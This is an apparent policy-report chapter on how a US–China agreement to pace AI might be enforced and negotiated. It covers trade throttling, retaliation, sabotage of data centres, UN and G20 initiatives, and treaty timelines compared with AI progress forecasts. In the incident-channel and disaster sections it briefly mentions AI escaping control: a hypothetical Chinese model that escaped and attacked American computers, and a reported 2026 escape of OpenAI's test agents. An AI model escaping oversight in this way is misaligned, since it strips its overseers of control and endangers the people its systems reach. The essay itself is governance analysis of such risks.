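Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, expect China to refuse permanent second place. They therefore argued in October 2026 that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. Throttling could restrict chips alone or trade more widely. In the model above, it would lower P for China, making a race less attractive than an agreement. The threat would work only if China expected the restrictions to end once it signed and kept its promises, since otherwise it would have no reason to sign.

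China can also use trade to put pressure on the United States. After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals essential for missiles, drones and other advanced products. GZERO Media calls the retaliation effective and says that Trump backed down. The two governments agreed a truce that autumn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, says the American AI boom also relies on many data-centre components from China.

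This makes trade a poor way for the United States to force China into an agreement. Trade might work better for enforcing an agreement both had accepted, because each could hurt the other's AI industry without military force. But trade restrictions would also hurt the country that imposed them and others that had done nothing wrong. Both governments already use them in other disputes, and restrictions already imposed over steel or Taiwan cannot deter cheating on AI.

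If the United States wanted a lasting tariff to be the penalty for breaking an AI agreement, Congress would probably have to authorise it in advance, which would make the threat more believable. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in February 2026 that the president cannot use an emergency-powers act to impose tariffs, because the power to tax belongs to Congress (CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup*). The administration then turned to another law, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Export controls on chips rest on separate powers.

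### Retaliation in kind

The simplest response to cheating is to resume the forbidden training too, which either country could do without help from an ally or permission from the UN. The nuclear treaties rested on this threat, and Russia still relies on it. Liang reports that after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

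The threat of retaliation works best if the injured side can catch up quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to its missiles if the United States abandoned the limits. A country that had paused AI development could restart within days if it had kept its chips and research teams together, but it might need months if it had dismantled them. An agreement that let both sides keep this capacity would make retaliation more credible, but it would also let either side cheat faster.

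Retaliation in kind would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and the cheater would have a head start. The threat would also be hard to believe from a government that signed because it thought the technology might kill its own citizens. Smaller steps would be more believable, such as carrying out one matching training run or suspending the next stage of the agreement, much as the United States held back new nuclear treaties until the Soviet Union gave up its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

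### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks could range from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would give its members a legal right to carry out similar attacks.

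The United States and China could each try to sabotage an AI project that broke the agreement, and other countries with skilled hackers might be able to as well. Sabotage would work best against a project that depended on a few large data centres. Unlike trade penalties, it could stop a cheater before it gained a lasting advantage. But past sabotage has delayed programmes more often than it has ended them. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran went on to install many more.

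Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. A government threatening sabotage would have to act earlier, on intelligence about how a rival was using its chips, and it could mistake permitted work for a forbidden project. The rival might treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be less likely to start a war, but defenders could fix the weakness it exploited, so the same method might not work twice.

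As in Iran, fear of attack would also give governments a reason to keep inspectors out, and they might bury their data centres or spread them out. Ruling out sabotage would make it easier for both countries to admit inspectors, but the agreement would then have no quick way to stop a government that was already close to a lasting advantage.

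## Whether states would agree, and how soon

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may train. The UN, China, Britain and France are promoting wider arrangements. As far as their sponsors had disclosed by early December 2026, none of these arrangements lets anyone inspect a developer or penalise a government.

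| Initiative | Who has joined | What they have agreed to do | Inspections or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving until February 2029 | Assess the evidence about AI | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Discuss policy, next in May 2027 | None |
| UN risk management framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | The Secretary-General wants independent oversight |
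| World AI Cooperation Organization (China) | 29 countries | Cooperate on technology and development | None reported |
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Support a set of principles | None reported |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Exchange views and report serious incidents | None |

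### The UN's panel, dialogue and summit

The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, according to Mills' *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). The United States led the first and China the second. More than 120 countries co-sponsored each, and both passed unanimously. Neither is binding, so governments gave up nothing by supporting them.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both limited to non-military AI. At the launch the next month, Guterres described the panel as the world's "early warning system" for AI, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that the panel warned in July 2026 that by the time governments have the evidence they need,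 it may be too late to use it.

Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. At the UN's AI for Good summit there that week, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker. The UN also launched a commission of more than 40 political and business leaders to widen access to AI. Its members include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but not the American or Chinese governments.

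The ITU made more progress on technical standards. In March 2025 it adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a shared testing system. This work is useful because an AI agency would need common tests. But whoever writes the tests helps decide which models count as safe, and Stokel-Walker reports that Chinese organisations have prepared for this work much more carefully than Western ones.

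On 23 November, Guterres opened a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). When the summit closed, he asked member states to begin discussing the framework, dpa-AFX reports. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

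"Independent oversight" could mean inspectors with a right to enter data centres, or a committee that reads what companies choose to send it. Guterres's other remarks in Bridgetown suggest something closer to the committee. He spoke of comparable assessments, shared terminology and lessons from serious incidents, and said countries need not all follow one model. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to organise any talks.

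### China, Britain and France

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. In November 2025, President Xi Jinping had said that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Most of its 29 signatories are low- and middle-income countries, and Mills says it emphasizes technology transfer and development. It appeals to countries that have little say in AI governance and little computing power. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, nearly all in the global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. The UN's technology envoy has said that fewer than 1,000 AI chips are available to researchers and developers in all of Africa.

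China also says the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It can support both bodies because neither asks to inspect its data centres. Few of the organisation's other members could train a frontier model, so even strict rules would mainly restrict China.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, few people know what form the compact would take. Burnham would need the approval of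 both the United States and China, and will probably begin with private talks. One person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to the "coalition of the willing" that supports Ukraine, which has worked on a post-war security plan for almost two years but has not yet produced one.

The Paris Call could carry a penalty sooner than the others. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. Civil aviation standards already carry a similar penalty. Governments would first have to turn the principles into requirements that a company could clearly meet or fail to meet.

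The US government, which rejects global governance of AI, has sought commitments from companies instead. On 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed an AI accord with the administration, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance by the end of January. These commitments are more specific than anything the UN has obtained, though the auditors will work for the companies they audit.

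### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

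After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country led China by at least a year, perhaps two, and that he was "not looking to open it up". ChinaTalk estimates the lead at only six to seven months, but Trump's belief affects the prospects of a deal more than the true figure does.

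The incident channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American computers, an early warning might stop Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. But neither government has said which incidents it would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

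On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, widened their agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

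After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest the two governments have come to a rule on AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Checking compliance would mean examining how each country's armed forces make decisions, which both have strong reasons to hide.

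Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That same week he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to regulate only its own companies.

The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. In early December it was still unclear whether the round had taken place.

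Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a trade dispute could easily interrupt it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The truce in the two countries' tariff war expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump had less room to deliver on his promises to Xi. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

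The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their diplomacy has not always included AI, even where it might have fitted. They recently issued a joint statement with President Putin, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

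### A promise that applies only if AI speeds up

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from people who build AI. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, but did not call for an immediate halt. IFP examined the letter's argument and found evidence that AI was taking over more of AI research. It thought the claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing was the right response rested on grounds that were harder to measure.

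IFP proposes conditional pacing. Governments would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to useful applications of existing models. IFP also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for a rapid acceleration and prepare ways to check compliance.

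States may be more willing to promise limits that take effect once AI reaches a set threshold than to accept limits immediately. A government that doubts AI will soon automate research should find such a promise easy to make, since it expects never to have to keep it. Once AI neared the threshold, however, the leading country would have a strong reason to argue that its companies had not reached it. The evidence would be in those companies' internal records, which outsiders can rarely see.

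American politics could also change. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump would probably veto such a law, and an American ban would not by itself restrain other countries.

### Treaty time and AI time

Governments have usually needed many years to get from a proposal to inspectors at work:

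| Agreement | Proposal | Signature | First inspections | Time from proposal to inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | 1939, when American planning began | June 1945 | 1948, when observers began monitoring truces | About 9 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | Early 1960s | About 8 years |
| NPT | 1958, by Ireland | July 1968 | 1972, after the first safeguards agreement under the treaty took effect | About 14 years |
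| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | Under 7 years |

The choice of starting date affects these figures. The UN Charter, for example, took less than a year to negotiate if we count from the great powers' meeting at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. The table also makes the UN and the NPT look faster than they were. Truce observers are not weapons inspectors, and the Security Council did not create its own weapons inspectorate until 1991, for Iraq. The NPT's safeguards did not cover West Germany and Japan, two of the countries most able to build a bomb, until 1977.

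AI is improving much faster than this. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

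At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and about sevenfold in the ten months between the first and second sessions of the UN's Global Dialogue. By the Manchester summit of November 2027, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even at the older estimate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach about 90 hours by then. Longer time horizons do not translate directly into danger, and no such trend can continue forever. The faster rate is useless as a forecast over the eight years it took to get the IAEA's inspectors to work, because it would multiply time horizons by a hundred million.

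Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research give a more practical deadline:

- In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.
- Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation of AI research by 2028, according to IFP.
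- A simple model by METR, which IFP also cites, has AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.
- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in a November 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

If governments proposed an AI inspectorate today and moved as fast as they did on the INF Treaty, inspectors would start work in the second half of 2033. At the IAEA's pace they would start around 2035, and at the NPT's around 2040. All three dates would be too late if any of the first three forecasts is right. If Erdil's median is right, inspectors would start several years early at the INF Treaty's or the IAEA's pace, but with almost no time to spare at the NPT's.

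The INF Treaty also shows that negotiating an agreement can take much longer than starting inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union needed six years to agree, but inspectors arrived only seven months after the signing. An AI agreement could likewise begin with inspectors counting chips, which needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that meters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years.

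The UN's own work on AI has been quick by its standards. Its members adopted a set of digital principles, the Global Digital Compact, in September 2024 and launched the Global Dialogue a year later. Guterres called this "multilateralism at its best". The Dialogue's first session, ten months after the launch, produced discussion but no rules. Kaspersen, an official at the engineering association IEEE, told Stokel-Walker that agreeing on a treaty before the 2027 session would be "difficult".

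### Would it take a disaster?

At the Geneva summit in July, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI rules. She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and said of the UN, "We would never be able to build this again."

Governments founded both the League of Nations and the UN after world wars. Besides frightening governments, the Second World War left the victors allied, their enemies defeated and the United States far stronger than any other country. An AI disaster would probably create none of those conditions. It could make an agreement harder to reach if Americans blamed a Chinese model for it, or if Chinese people blamed an American one. Bessent already describes Chinese models as dangerous and says that attackers are using them.

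A shock can also fail to produce agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan ten months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown governments how dangerous nuclear weapons were. States later agreed to the NPT, although no single disaster prompted it.

Crises have been better at speeding up modest commitments. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board within months, but it cannot force any country to follow its advice. enikos.gr reports that Burnham hopes to repeat Gordon Brown's success in uniting the G20 after that crisis, though so far there has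 been no crash to push governments to act.

The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Within three months of the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July, the two leading powers agreed to an incident channel, but the escape did not lead to an international limit on training. A worse incident might produce a stronger response. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects something like that in military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes would continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and urged governments to prepare before then.

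Waiting for a disaster is risky because the first one could be too large to recover from, especially if it involved AI that nobody could control. Governments also make bad rules in a hurry. IFP fears measures such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would block useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

Governments could reduce that danger by drafting rules beforehand, as Pasvolsky's team did for the UN, but so far the most detailed draft treaty on superintelligence comes from private researchers.
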